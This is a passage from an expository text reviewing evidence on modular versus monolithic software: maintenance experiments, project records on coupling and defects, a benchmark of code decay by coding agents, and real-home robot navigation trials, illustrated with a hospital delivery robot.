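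## Experiments on changing modular and monolithic programs

A written interface between *open door* and *ride lift* should let an engineer change one module without studying the other. To test this, researchers have given programmers versions of the same program divided in different ways, then timed them making a change or asked them questions about the code. These experiments are relevant to two of the claims made for modular robots: that engineers can repair them more easily, and that people can still understand them as they grow.

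### Nineteen minutes or eighty-six

The largest effect comes from an experiment that Korson and Vaishnavi reported in 1986, in which programmers had to change an inventory and sales program written in Pascal. The modular version had about 1,000 lines and kept the details that the change would affect in one place. The experimenters made the monolithic version by replacing every procedure call with the procedure's full text, which produced about 1,400 lines that did the same job. The change took an average of 19.3 minutes in the modular version and 85.9 minutes in the monolithic one, according to *Replication's Role in Software Engineering* (Brooks, Roper and colleagues, 2008).

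Some of that gap may come from duplicated code. If three of the delivery robot's task modules call *align*, a programmer can improve it with one edit. In a monolith made by Korson's method, the code for *align* would appear three times, and a programmer who updated only two of the copies would create a bug. The experiment therefore measures the benefit of module boundaries together with the benefit of keeping shared code in one place.

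Korson and Vaishnavi ran four such experiments with seven professionals and nine students. The Shape of Code's *Modular vs. monolithic programs* (2019), a blog post, reanalyses the times from all four and estimates that the effect of structure was about twice as large as the difference between programmers, or 1.5 times as large without two very slow participants. This is unusual, because differences between programmers normally outweigh the effect of any technique. But everyone did the tasks in the same order, so the reanalysis could not separate the effect of structure from that of practice.

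### A replication with a much smaller gap

Daly, Brooks and colleagues repeated the inventory experiment with students in *Verification of Results in Software Maintenance Through External Replication* (1994). The students took an average of 48 minutes to change the modular program and 59.1 minutes to change the monolith, a gap small enough to be due to chance. They were slower than Korson's participants on the modular program but faster on the monolith. The Shape of Code calls this odd, because a difference in ability between the groups should have shifted both times in the same direction.

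The likely explanation is that the two halves of the new group were not equally able. Brooks and colleagues went back to a short pretest that everybody had taken and found that all nine people who worked on the monolith ranked among the twelve fastest. Random assignment had given the monolith to the better programmers, which would hide some of the advantage of modular code.

The participants also differed in how much of the code they studied. The four slowest people on the modular program had all studied more of it than the change required. The two fastest on the monolith said afterwards that they didn't really understand it and had just looked for the lines to edit. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, saw similar behaviour in expert programmers modifying a complex Pascal program, who tried to understand only the parts they thought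 relevant.

This strategy works well when programmers are timed, but it could be risky in a robot. Suppose a programmer makes *open door* grip harder by changing a force setting, without noticing that *hand over tray* uses the same setting. The robot now grips the tray too hard for a nurse to pull it free, but the experiment ends once the door opens and the test passes, so it doesn't record this bug.

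The replication was also too small to rule out a real benefit. Its gap was about half the standard deviation between participants. An 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size would require about 64 people in each group, and only nine people worked on the monolith. Together, the two experiments suggest that modular code probably saves time on this kind of change, but how much is very unclear.

Results in this field often fail to replicate. Brooks and colleagues cite a survey of software experiments from 1993 to 2002 that found only nine replications by independent teams, six of which did not confirm the original result. FORRT's *A controlled experiment in maintenance*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat a well-known experiment that compared design patterns (standard solutions to common design problems) with simpler code. Two had mixed results and one failed.

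### Easier to change, harder to explain

Parnas expected modular programs to be easier both to change and to understand. A more recent experiment suggests that a program can have one of these benefits without the other. Tempero, Blincoe and Lottridge (2023), in *An Experiment on the Effects of Modularity on Code Modification and Understanding*, gave 40 students half an hour to change the order in which a Java program listed its results. The order was controlled by one line in a clearly visible place in the more modular design, and by ten lines in the middle of a 65-line method in the less modular one.

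Nine of the 20 students with the more modular design finished the change, compared with three of the 20 with the other design. If structure made no difference, a gap this large would occur about 4% of the time by the researchers' test, or about 8% by a stricter exact test. This is moderate evidence that the more modular design helped.

The students also answered four questions about which parts of the program displayed and ordered the results. Those with the more modular design averaged 2.4 correct answers and the others 3.0, although this difference could more easily be due to chance. Eleven students with the less modular design answered every question correctly, but only three of them finished the change. The other eight knew where the code was but couldn't change it in time. With the more modular design, all seven students who answered every question correctly finished, and so did two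 who hadn't.

Finding the right code and changing it are different problems. An engineer might know at once that the fault is in *open door* but spend a week fixing a tangled function inside it. Another might fix a small, tidy module in minutes without being able to explain how the robot gets from the pharmacy to the ward.

Woodfield, Dunsmore and Shen (1981), in *The Effect of Modularization and Comments on Program Comprehension*, tested how well 48 experienced programmers understood a program, using eight versions of it and a 20-question quiz. The versions covered four ways of structuring the code, including a monolith and a division by function, each with and without comments. The programmers did significantly better with a modular structure built from abstract data types than with any other structure, and comments also helped.

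An abstract data type combines data with the only operations allowed to read or change it, so other code doesn't depend on how the data is stored. This is close to the design Parnas recommended, so Woodfield and colleagues' result supports his advice about where to put module boundaries as well as the general idea of using modules. In the delivery robot, other modules could call *ride lift* to find the quickest lift, but couldn't read its table of waiting times directly.

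### The experience of the maintainer

Differences in experience may explain why Woodfield's experienced participants understood a modular program better, while Tempero's students, if anything, understood one worse. Arisholm and Sjøberg (2004) tested the effect of experience directly in *Evaluating the Effect of a Delegated versus Centralized Control Style*. They had 99 professional consultants and 59 students each change one of two Java designs that did the same job.

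In the centralised design, one class (a unit of code that combines data and operations) carried out most of the program's operations and used the others as helpers. In the delegated design, which experts usually recommend, each class handled its own data and decisions. In a robot, a centralised mission layer would read every sensor and call *drive*, *turn* and *grip* itself, while a delegated one would call *open door* and leave the details to the module.

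Senior consultants changed the delegated design faster than the centralised one. Junior consultants and undergraduates had serious trouble understanding the delegated design and did much better with the centralised one. A reader has to move from class to class to follow a single action through delegated code, and a beginner can lose track of where the decision was made.

The best way to divide a robot's code may therefore depend on who will maintain it. If a hospital buys a robot designed by senior engineers and has a junior technician maintain it, the recommended design might lead to more mistakes than a plainer one. The effect of structure changed direction with experience, which also limits what experiments with students alone can show.

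### Small programs and well-chosen changes

A patient programmer can read all 1,000 lines of Korson's inventory program in an afternoon, but the software of a commercial robot is too large for that. *Comprehension of 'Large' Programs in the Context of a Program Maintenance Task* (1987) describes experienced computer scientists adding features to a telephone switching system of about 9,000 lines, which is still small by current standards. Their reading strategies differed somewhat from those researchers had seen with much smaller programs.

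Small programs could make boundaries look less useful than they are, since a programmer who can read everything has less need to rely on an interface. But the choice of task could make boundaries look more useful than they are, because Korson's modular program had been designed to keep the requested kind of change in one place, and Tempero and colleagues chose their two designs by how well each suited the change they had in mind. Boundaries help most with changes their designer foresaw. New door handles affect only *open door*, but if the hospital wants the robot to announce every action aloud in two languages, an engineer may have to edit every task module, and the boundaries would then save little or no work.

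A fairer test would use several changes, including some that nobody anticipated when drawing the module boundaries. Researchers could ask people to make the same ten changes to a behaviour tree and a state machine that control the same robot, then run both for a month. The month matters because timed experiments usually end when the requested change works, so they can show how structure affects a set task but not how many faults the change will cause two years later, when other people have built on it.

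These experiments also involved only code that people can read. If *open door* contains a neural network and the robot starts to scrape door frames, the engineer collects new examples or changes the score and retrains the network, rather than looking for a line to edit. How quickly a student can find ten lines of Java is weak evidence about how long retraining would take or what else it would alter.

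### Coding agents that extend their own programs

A coding agent can extend a program eight times in an hour or two, whereas paying 40 people to do it would be expensive. For *SlopCodeBench*, Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 programming problems with a total of 196 checkpoints and tested 15 models on them. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new requirement and has to extend the program it wrote for the previous ones, with no record of its earlier reasoning.

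In one problem, an agent must write a tool that searches source code. The tool must first search Python files, then JavaScript and C++ files as well. Later it must match patterns by the structure of the code and make automatic corrections, and at the last checkpoint it must handle three more languages. An agent that keeps each language in its own module can add others with little disruption, but one that scatters details of Python through the program will have to rewrite much of it twice. The researchers specify only what the program must do, so the agent decides whether to use modules at all, and it never sees the tests.

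They measure the decay of the code in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already very complex. For each function f, they calculate

mass(f) = CC(f) × √SLOC(f)

SLOC is the number of lines of source code. CC is cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent routes through the function and rises by one with each simple yes-or-no decision. Erosion is then

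(mass of all functions with CC above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions)

Suppose the code for *open door* has one main function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, so its mass is 16 × √100, or 160. Eight smaller functions each have a complexity of 4 and 25 lines, so each has a mass of 20 and their total is 160. Erosion is 160 ÷ 320, or 0.5. A coding agent then adds sliding doors, fire doors and radio-controlled doors by putting more branches into the main function, which grows to a complexity of 25 and 144 lines. Its mass is now 300, and erosion rises to 300 ÷ 460, or 0.65. If the agent had written three more small functions instead, erosion would have fallen to 160 ÷ 380, or 0.42.

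Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate the structure of other lines or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as rebuilding a list for no reason.

### Growing programs and growing functions

No agent solved a whole problem. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of checkpoints. This standard is strict because each checkpoint includes the tests from earlier ones, so one early mistake can cause failures at every later checkpoint. When Orlanski and colleagues counted only the tests for the new requirement, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of checkpoints.

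Erosion rose over the course of a problem in 77% of cases, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. The average number of highly complex functions in a program rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had discarded a standard tool for reading the user's options and written two nearly identical branches for each of seven options instead of a shared function. Coding agents for robots patched their programs in a similar way.

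Across all agents, the share of checkpoints where the program met its core requirements fell from 64.6% at the start to 35.5% at the end, while the cost of each checkpoint more than doubled. The decaying code may have caused these changes, or later requirements may simply be harder. To separate the two explanations, researchers could, at the fifth checkpoint, give some agents a clean program written by people and let others continue with their own. Orlanski and colleagues never replace the agent's code, because they want each agent to keep building on its early decisions.

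Their own figures also weaken the evidence for a link between failure and erosion, the concentration of complexity in a few functions. A program's erosion had almost no correlation with its pass rate at the next checkpoint (−0.018). The number of lines was a better predictor. Longer programs were somewhat more likely to fail at the next checkpoint (a correlation of −0.212 with pass rate) and more expensive to extend (0.502 with cost).

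### Agents and human projects

The researchers also measured 473 Python projects on GitHub, from hobby programs to major frameworks. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, and verbosity averaged 0.19 and 0.44 respectively. The human code also got worse over time, but by much smaller steps. Among the projects with enough history to measure, verbosity rose in 68% and erosion in 53%. Erosion grew by 0.0053 between sampled versions of the human projects, compared with 0.0264 per checkpoint in the agents' programs.

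Each checkpoint adds a substantial feature, whereas a change to a human project may correct one line, so these steps are not equivalent. The comparison also includes only projects that people chose to maintain, not those they abandoned as hopeless. The difference in average erosion is harder to dismiss. A short program with one big function could score badly just because it is short, but hobby projects averaged 0.33 and the most popular ones 0.37, so project size probably doesn't explain a gap this wide.

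### Cleaner code with the same failures

Agents can write tidier code when asked. In one set of runs, the prompt told them to group related functions, avoid functions that do everything, and keep nesting shallow, which comes close to asking for modules. Newer models can also write tidier code at a higher effort setting. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the current leaderboard, includes several models run at both medium and very high effort. The table shows each change, with the number of checkpoints out of 196 where the program passed every test.

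| Model | What changed | Checkpoints passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Prompt asks for quality | 22 → 22 | 0.64 → 0.42 | 0.46 → 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt asks for quality | 21 → 18 | 0.51 → 0.28 | 0.33 → 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompt asks for quality | 29 → 18 | 0.49 → 0.21 | 0.32 → 0.21 |
| GPT-6 Astra | More effort | 29 → 32 | 0.70 → 0.56 | 0.23 → 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | More effort | 30 → 26 | 0.79 → 0.75 | 0.39 → 0.36 |
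| Claude Opus 5.5 | More effort | 28 → 25 | 0.70 → 0.50 | 0.35 → 0.24 |

The code became cleaner in all six cases, but the number of checkpoints passed rose in only one. Most of the changes in checkpoints passed are small enough to be due to chance, and the prompt or the extra effort may have had other effects. Still, if erosion were a major cause of failure over a few checkpoints, GPT-5.5 should have passed more of them when its erosion was halved, but it passed 11 fewer.

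Asking for quality brought average erosion in code from GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below that of the human projects, but it mostly gave the agents a better start. Their code usually kept getting worse at each checkpoint, and only GPT-5.4 ended with cleaner code than it started with. A hospital that relied on a prompt to keep its robot's code modular would probably need another way to enforce the boundaries as the program grew.

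The newest models have not solved the problem. GPT-6 Astra's best run passed 16.3% of checkpoints, compared with 14.8% for GPT-5.5. Its code had less repetition, which brought verbosity slightly below the human average, but still concentrated decisions in a few functions, which kept erosion well above the human average.

SlopCodeBench lets each agent choose its own program structure, so it doesn't compare modular programs with monolithic ones. An experiment on the claim about robots would give half the agents fixed interfaces that they can't edit, let the other half choose their own structure, and count how often a change to one task breaks another. The benchmark's tests from earlier checkpoints could be used to count these failures. However, a robot never encounters exactly the same physical conditions twice, while the benchmark's problems are command-line tools and web services, where the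 same input can produce the same result every time.

Neither measure would work on a learned policy. An *open door* module that loads a neural network might need only ten lines of code. It could have no duplicated lines and an erosion of zero both before and after the network learned to shove.

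## Project records on module size, coupling and program growth

Timed experiments stop when the requested change works, but a project's records cover years of changes. Version control systems, which store every edit to a program, show which files people changed together, and bug trackers show which edits fixed faults. Researchers can use these records to check whether modular programs have fewer bugs. But nobody chose at random which programs to make modular, so a modular program with few bugs may just have had better programmers. Most of the records also come from ordinary software, such as spreadsheets and operating systems.

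### Small modules and defects per line

Studies of software projects have not consistently found that small modules have fewer defects per line, the pattern we would expect if they were easier to get right. *Software Errors and Complexity* (Basili and Perricone, 1984) found that larger modules had fewer errors per line in a Fortran program for planning satellite missions. Hatton (1997) argued that modules of roughly 200 to 400 lines did better than smaller or larger ones. Fenton and Ohlsson (2000) found that size did not explain fault density in two releases of a telephone switching system. El Emam and colleagues (2002) studied classes in object-oriented programs and found no size threshold at which faults became more likely.

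The 1984 result could have arisen because dividing code into more modules really does add faults. Suppose that one module in five has an interface fault, regardless of the module's length, and that the code inside modules has five faults per 1,000 lines. A 1,000-line program made of two 500-line modules would have 5.4 faults on average. The same program in twenty 50-line modules would have nine, because it has ten times as many interfaces.

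But defects per line can also mislead. Suppose all code has five faults per 1,000 lines, scattered at random, and a researcher's records list only the modules in which somebody found a fault. About 78% of the 50-line modules have no faults, so the records omit them. The rest have at least one fault each and average about 23 per 1,000 lines. Nearly all the 500-line modules have a fault, so those in the records average about 5 per 1,000 lines. The small modules look four times worse even though the code is equally good.

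Sharing code can raise the number of faults per 1,000 lines even when it reduces the total number of faults. For example, a 1,400-line robot program with three copies of *align* and 14 faults has 10 faults per 1,000 lines. If engineers replace the copies with one shared module, leaving 1,000 lines and 12 faults, the program has fewer faults but its rate rises to 12 per 1,000 lines.

In Fenton and Ohlsson's records, the modules with the most faults before release were among those with the fewest afterwards, possibly because testers had examined them more closely. A hospital that compared modules only by the faults its supplier found in testing might therefore distrust the wrong one. These four studies give engineers no good reason to split *open door* merely to make it shorter, or to merge it with *ride lift* to make it longer.

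### How far a change can travel

A short module can still affect the whole program if everything else depends on it. MacCormack, Baldwin and Rusnak (2012), in *Exploring the duality between product and organizational architectures*, measure this with propagation cost, the average share of a program's files that a change to one file could affect.

The calculation starts with a dependency matrix, a square grid that lists every file along both sides. A tool reads the code and marks a cell whenever the file in that row calls a function in the file in that column. The researchers then add indirect dependencies. If A uses B and B uses C, a change to C could affect A, so they mark that cell too. Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the chains of two links, multiplying again gives the chains of three, and so on. Every file also counts as depending on itself. For a program with N files,

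propagation cost = marked cells ÷ N²

In an example with four files from the delivery robot, the mission file (A) uses *open door* (B), which uses *align* (C). The fourth file, a battery log (D), neither uses the other three nor is used by them.

| This file depends on | Mission (A) | *Open door* (B) | *Align* (C) | Battery log (D) |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Mission (A) | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| *Open door* (B) | | ✓ | ✓ | |
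| *Align* (C) | | | ✓ | |
| Battery log (D) | | | | ✓ |

Seven of the 16 cells are marked, so the propagation cost is 44%. Now a programmer wants the robot to line up faster when a delivery is urgent, and makes *align* look up the deadline in the mission file. This adds a link from C to A and closes a loop. Each of the first three files now depends on all three, so ten cells are marked and the propagation cost rises to 62.5%. An edit to the mission file can now change how the robot lines up with a door, which was not possible before the new link.

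Propagation cost counts only the dependencies that a tool detects in the code. MacCormack and colleagues looked for function calls, but a robot whose parts exchange messages through ROS has many dependencies that such a tool would miss. The tool would also miss the effect of a retrained *open door* that leaves the robot 30 centimetres closer to the wall, because the two modules affect each other through the robot's position and neither calls the other. A low propagation cost therefore can't show that the effects of learning will stay within the module that learned.

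Copying code also lowers the score. If three task modules share one *align* file, seven of 16 cells have a mark, or 44%. If each task gets its own copy, there are six files, and nine of 36 cells have a mark, or 25%. The program looks more modular, but an engineer who finds a fault in *align* has to correct it in three places.

### Linux, Mozilla and the teams behind them

*Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2006) compared the Linux operating system, built by volunteers around the world, with the first version of the Mozilla web browser, which came from a commercial company. Linux was more modular. After Mozilla's developers redesigned the browser to increase its modularity, it was significantly more modular than both its first version and Linux.

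The redesign matters more than the comparison with Linux, because a browser and an operating system do different jobs and may need different structures, while Mozilla did much the same job before and after the redesign. The result shows that people can substantially change a program's structure when they set out to. The researchers didn't compare defects, so the result doesn't show that the new version had fewer bugs.

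In a 2012 study, MacCormack and colleagues compared programs that did the same job to test the idea that a program's structure mirrors the organisation that builds it. People who work in one room can easily agree to share a variable, whereas volunteers in 27 countries need to be able to work without asking one another. The table gives the propagation cost of each program.

| Type of program | Built by scattered contributors | Built by a close-knit team |
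|---|---|---|
| Accounting | GnuCash, 7.7% | MyBooks, 47.1% |
| Word processing | AbiWord, 8.3% | StarWriter, 41.8% |
| Spreadsheet | Gnumeric, 23.6% | StarCalc, 54.3% |
| Operating system | Linux, 7.2% | Solaris, 22.6% |
| Operating system, similar size | Linux, 7.2% | XNU, 24.8% |
| Database | MySQL, 11.3% | Berkeley DB, 43.2% |

In every pair, the close-knit team's program had a coupling score two to six times as high as the scattered contributors' program. If team type made no difference, the scattered contributors would have the more modular program in all five product categories only about 3% of the time. On average, a change to one file in Solaris could affect more than 2,400 others, too many to check by hand.

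The gap came from how direct links joined up into longer chains, not from how many there were. Gnumeric had slightly more direct links than StarCalc in proportion to its size, but less than half the propagation cost. Gnumeric was also the least modular of the open-source programs and had only 19 contributors, compared with 138 for GnuCash, which fits the idea that small teams build more tightly connected programs.

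Survivorship bias could also explain part of the pattern. The researchers included only open-source projects that had become large and successful. A tangled project might never have attracted enough volunteers to reach that size, while a company could keep paying people to work on tangled code. If so, scattered teams don't necessarily write more modular programs, because their tangled projects may have failed before they could be included in the study.

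Either explanation raises a practical concern for a robot company. If two engineers at neighbouring desks maintain both *open door* and *ride lift*, they have little need for a written interface, and one of them may well let the lift module read the arm angles that the door module left in memory.

### Coupled code and bug fixes

Researchers need both a program's code and its repair history to connect structure with bugs. In *System Design and the Cost of Architectural Complexity*, Sturtevant (2013) used both to study successive releases of one large commercial program. He sorted its files by how many other files they depended on, and how many depended on them, directly or indirectly.

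The robot's *drive* function is a utility file, because many files use it and it uses few others. The mission layer is a control file, which uses many files and is used by few. A core file has many links in both directions, and a peripheral file has few in either. According to a summary in DX's *The Cost of Architectural Complexity*, utility files had 48% more defects than peripheral files, control files had 2.4 times as many, and core files had 3.4 times as many. Files whose own code had many branches had 2.1 times as many bug fixes as simple ones. A file's links to other files therefore mattered about as much as the complexity of its own code.

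MacCormack and Sturtevant (2016), in *Technical debt and system architecture*, compared two commercial systems of similar size, one with a hierarchical structure and one with a large core. In both, tightly coupled files needed more defect-related work than loosely coupled ones, so the earlier pattern is less likely to be peculiar to one program.

Dependency loops seem to be harmful in their own right. Sosa, Mihm and Browning (2013) found that their effect on the number of defects was about as large as that of modularity. In the four-file example, the link from *align* back to the mission file created such a loop. Engineers can search for loops automatically and break them. In this case, the mission layer can pass the deadline to *open door*, which passes it to *align*. The new feature still works, and the propagation cost returns to 44%.

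Some dependencies never appear as function calls. Cataldo and colleagues (2009) compared several kinds of dependency in projects from two companies, using customer-reported faults. Dependencies between files that people tended to change together explained more of the variation in faults than dependencies through the code. MacCormack and colleagues summarise an earlier study of a single project, in which changes to such files also took longer, and programmers finished tasks sooner when the people whose code was connected talked to each other.

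A robot company could use the same kind of record. If engineers adjust *ride lift* within a week of almost every retraining of *open door*, the two modules depend on each other, even if the design diagram shows them as separate. This is one of the few measures in the project records that could work for learned modules, because it requires only dates and file names. But it needs a history of changes, so engineers can't use it to anticipate problems from the first retraining.

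### Size, age and busy files

A core file could have more bugs for reasons unrelated to coupling. It may be longer, or it may be older, which gives people more time to find its faults. Most importantly, it may change more often because many new features require changes to it, and each edit can introduce a mistake.

Suppose engineers edit *align* 60 times in a year and introduce six bugs, and edit *hand over tray* 20 times and introduce two. *Align* has three times as many bugs, close to the ratio between core and peripheral files in Sturtevant's records, but one in ten edits causes a bug in both modules. Removing some links to *align* would help only if it also reduced the number of edits.

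Researchers can control for such differences statistically, which sometimes weakens the link. *The Relationship between Evolutionary Coupling and Defects in Large Industrial Software* (2017) examined files that change together and found that a link between this coupling and defects was less likely in parts of the program with fewer files and fewer developers. The link also varied with the type of defect. Coupling may therefore do most harm where many people work on many files, and a start-up with three engineers may gain little from removing it.

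Task difficulty is harder to adjust for. Finding a safe way through a crowded corridor needs information from cameras, maps, wheels and the delivery list, so the code will have many links and probably many bugs, however well it is written. Splitting it into modules would spread the bugs over more files without making the task any easier.

The records make it plausible that coupling causes bugs, since the two are correlated in several companies and with different measures. But a robot maker can't use them to estimate how many bugs a better structure would prevent. A convincing study would follow one program through a restructuring, as with Mozilla, and compare the bugs per edit in restructured files with those in similar files left unchanged.

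### Programs that keep growing

Proponents of modular robot code also claim that it stays understandable as it grows. The classic statement of why this is difficult is the computer scientist Meir Lehman's laws of software evolution, which describe how programs change over years of use. His second law is that a program becomes more complex as developers change it, unless they work to reduce that complexity. His sixth is that developers have to keep adding functions to keep users satisfied.

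Eclipse, a program for writing software, fits the law of growth well. Over the four successive versions measured in *Legacy Software Restructuring* (Anquetil and Laval, 2012), it grew from 417,109 to 969,078 lines and from 101 to 307 packages (folders of related code). Its developers restructured it twice in that time, partly to break up a section they called monolithic.

Anquetil and Laval wanted to know whether standard measures would show the improvement. Cohesion measures how closely the parts of one module depend on each other, so a good restructuring should raise cohesion and lower coupling. In the main restructuring, coupling fell in 70 packages and rose in 48, as expected, but cohesion fell in 58 and rose in only 32. Over all four versions, average cohesion fell from 0.099 to 0.076 and average coupling rose from 0.058 to 0.065.

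Either the restructuring failed or the measures are poor. The formula for cohesion suggests that the measures are at least part of the problem. It divides the number of links inside a module by the square of the number of classes. A module with 10 classes and 30 links scores 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. If it grows to 20 classes and 60 links, its score halves to 60 ÷ 400, or 0.15, although its classes are as well connected as before, with three links each.

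Propagation cost has the reverse problem, because it can fall as a program grows even when engineers have just as much to check after a change. MacCormack and colleagues report that it stayed level or fell with growth in every program they had analysed. Suppose a robot's software consists of ten separate modules, each with ten files that all depend on one another. A change to one file can affect ten of the 100 files, so the propagation cost is 10%. If the software grows to 20 such modules, the propagation cost falls to 5%, but a change to one file can still affect ten files.

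Zanetti and Schweitzer (2012), in *A Network Perspective on Software Modularity*, used a measure that corrects for chance, and followed 28 Java projects month by month:

Q = (share of links inside modules − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

If 80% of a program's links stay inside its modules, and 20% would do so if links were placed at random, Q is (0.8 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or 0.75. A score of 1 means that no link crosses a module boundary, and 0 means that the share of links inside modules is the same as random placement would produce.

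Azureus, a file-sharing program, had one of the largest falls in Q, while Jena, a toolkit for programmers, had one of the largest rises, even though the two grew by similar amounts. Zanetti and Schweitzer suggest that Jena's developers took more care because other programmers had to work with its structure, whereas Azureus's users saw only what it did. A hospital, like an Azureus user, can see whether the medicines arrive but not whether the robot's modules still match their boundaries.

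Jena isn't a counterexample to Lehman's second law, because the law makes an exception for programs whose developers work against complexity. That exception makes the law hard to disprove, since anyone can say afterwards that the developers of a program that stayed tidy must have done such work. Still, Jena shows that growth alone doesn't make decay inevitable, even though the code in SlopCodeBench usually decayed when agents extended it.

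*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution*, by MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, followed a commercial program through successive releases. According to *Empirical evidence for code modularity*, a blog post on the research, this program also became more modular while growing 17-fold in 15 years. Loosely coupled parts eventually stopped changing, but tightly coupled parts kept needing edits and were almost impossible to remove.

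This finding suggests that early boundaries matter most. If the first version of a delivery robot lets every task module read the arm angles directly, engineers may still be working around that ten years later, even if every module added since is clean. The finding also complicates comparisons of code by age, since the oldest code in a program may be tightly coupled because nobody could remove it, not because code becomes more coupled with time.

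### Growth by copying

Much robot software grows by copying existing code. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (Fares and Herbold, 2026) studied four engineers at AKE Technologies, a German company that programs industrial robots. One of their most common tasks is to copy routines from a finished project, rename the variables, adjust the details and call the new routines in the right places. Each edit is simple, but making all of them consistently is difficult.

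Copying helps such a company because its customers' production lines are similar but not identical, and an engineer who edits one customer's copy can't break another customer's robot. A shared module would save repeated work, but every change to it would need testing on every customer's line. With copying, however, when somebody finds a fault in the original, some copies may have changed too much for the same correction to work.

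The number of near-identical routines can also grow quickly. In another task, the engineers had to write a forward and a backward movement between every pair of positions. Five positions need 20 routines, and ten need 90. If somebody later moves one of the ten positions and it needs a new approach path, the engineers may have to check 18 routines.

The four engineers did six kinds of task with and without a coding agent, on two days eight weeks apart. The agent ran an open-weight model on the company's own server because customers' data had to stay there. It made the engineers more productive only when they needed highly repetitive code. With four engineers and a fairly weak model, the study is weak evidence of what the best agents could do, but it suggests a risk for program growth. If an agent mainly makes repetitive code easier to write, engineers have less reason to write one general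 routine that takes two positions as inputs, and the program will contain more copies to maintain.

### Boundaries in the wrong place

A program can have many modules and still divide its code among them badly. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *PairSmell*, looked for such mistakes in 20 projects written in C, C++ or Java. They treated each folder of code as a module and ran four tools that propose how to group files based on the dependencies between them. They counted two files as wrongly separated if all four tools grouped them together but the developers had put them in different folders, and as wrongly combined if all four tools put them apart but the developers had kept them in one folder.

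The study found 73,536 wrongly separated pairs and 186,467 wrongly combined ones. These were only 0.05% of all separated pairs and 4.8% of all combined pairs, but they involved 14.6% and 20.4% of the files in an average project, respectively. The percentages stayed stable as the projects grew, so developers evidently did not routinely correct these problems.

Wrongly separated files changed together almost three times as often as other separated files, and wrongly combined files changed together 35% less often than others in the same folder. In the robot's code, *ride lift* and the code that folds the arm might be in different folders, although nearly every edit to one requires an edit to the other. *Open door* and *hand over tray* might share a folder only because the same person wrote them.

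The results partly support the researchers' method. The four programs group files largely by their dependencies, and a file that calls another will often need to change with it, whatever folders they are in. Moving the two into one folder would make the connection easier to see but wouldn't remove it. Cataldo's records suggest that changing files together often leads to a defect, though it isn't a defect in itself.

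In *What Characterizes Pairwise Modular Smells?*, Zhong, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) later studied 11 Java projects to find which features of a pair of files predict these disagreements. The number of other parts the two files depended on was the most useful clue for wrongly separated pairs, and the similarity of the words in the two files was the most useful for wrongly combined pairs. Engineers could check both before drawing a boundary, at least for code they can read. Neither clue would help with the learned part of *open door*, because a file of neural network weights contains no words and calls no functions.

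### The price of moving a boundary

The records show that modular code has drawbacks too. Shared modules tend to have more defects; utility files had 48% more than peripheral files. Each extra interface is another place for a mistake, which may be why the smallest modules in Basili and Perricone's study did worst. A badly placed boundary makes people edit two modules instead of one.

Correcting module boundaries afterwards takes a lot of work. Zhong and colleagues cite an industrial case study in which restructuring a whole system cost too much to be practical. They also note that a proposed restructuring can require moving classes between modules up to 170 times, even when its designers try to minimise the work. They therefore look for individual pairs to fix.

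In a robot that learns, moving a step from one module to another takes more work than editing the code. If engineers move arm folding from *open door* to *ride lift*, they have to rewrite the exit conditions of the first module and the entry conditions of the second, retrain the door policy to stop at the new point, and test *ride lift* from every arm position in which *open door* may now end.

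## Trials of modular and end-to-end learning on robots

Project records mostly cover human-written code, so they provide little evidence about learned modules in moving robots. In robot trials, researchers test such modules directly by giving a modular system and an end-to-end one the same tasks and counting how often each succeeds.

### Six unfamiliar homes

Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, tested a wheeled robot in six unfamiliar homes, where it had to find a chair, couch, potted plant, toilet, television or bed. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within a metre of the right kind of object in at most 200 steps, and failed if it hit things more than 20 times. They tested three control methods with ten runs each per home, or 60 runs per method.

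The modular method builds a floor plan from the robot's depth camera and marks the objects it recognises. A learned policy uses the plan to pick a place to explore, and an ordinary path planner drives the robot there. The classical method differs only in replacing the learned policy with a fixed rule that sends the robot to the nearest unexplored area. The end-to-end method feeds the camera images into a neural network that outputs each movement.

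| Method | Success in simulation | Success in real homes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Modular learning | 81% | 90% |
| Classical | 78% | 80% |
| End-to-end learning | 77% | 23% |

The last row exaggerates the fall because its two figures belong to different policies. Gervet and colleagues trained four end-to-end policies and tried each ten times in one home. The policy that scored 77% in simulation failed all ten runs. They then tested the policy that did best in that home in all six homes, where it scored 23%, down from 48% in simulation.

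Even so, the end-to-end policy succeeded in only 14 of its 60 runs, compared with 54 for the modular method. The classical method succeeded in 48, and the difference between 48 and 54 could be due to chance. The trial is therefore stronger evidence for dividing the software into modules than for putting learning in the exploration module.

Gervet and colleagues attribute the end-to-end failures to the difference between simulated and real images. To measure this difference, they trained a separate vision model to outline objects in simulated images. Its accuracy score fell from 0.45 to 0.10 when they tested it on real images. The same difference affects an end-to-end policy at every step, and the policy's errors accumulate.

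The exploration policy receives a floor plan made of 5-centimetre squares, not images. The floor plan looks much the same in a simulated home as in a real one. In Parnas's terms, the mapping module hides the room's appearance from the rest of the robot. The module boundary helped because it hid this information, and a modular robot whose parts passed raw images to one another could have failed in the same way as the end-to-end policy. The researchers didn't test an end-to-end policy that receives only labelled outlines, so the trial can't separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of simpler input.

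### Four modular systems from 2026

Many end-to-end robots now run a vision-language-action model pretrained on large collections of robot data. In 2026, four teams compared modular systems with π0.5, one such model from the company Physical Intelligence, or with a model built on it. Three of the modular systems contained the same model they were compared with, so those trials mostly compare two ways of using it.

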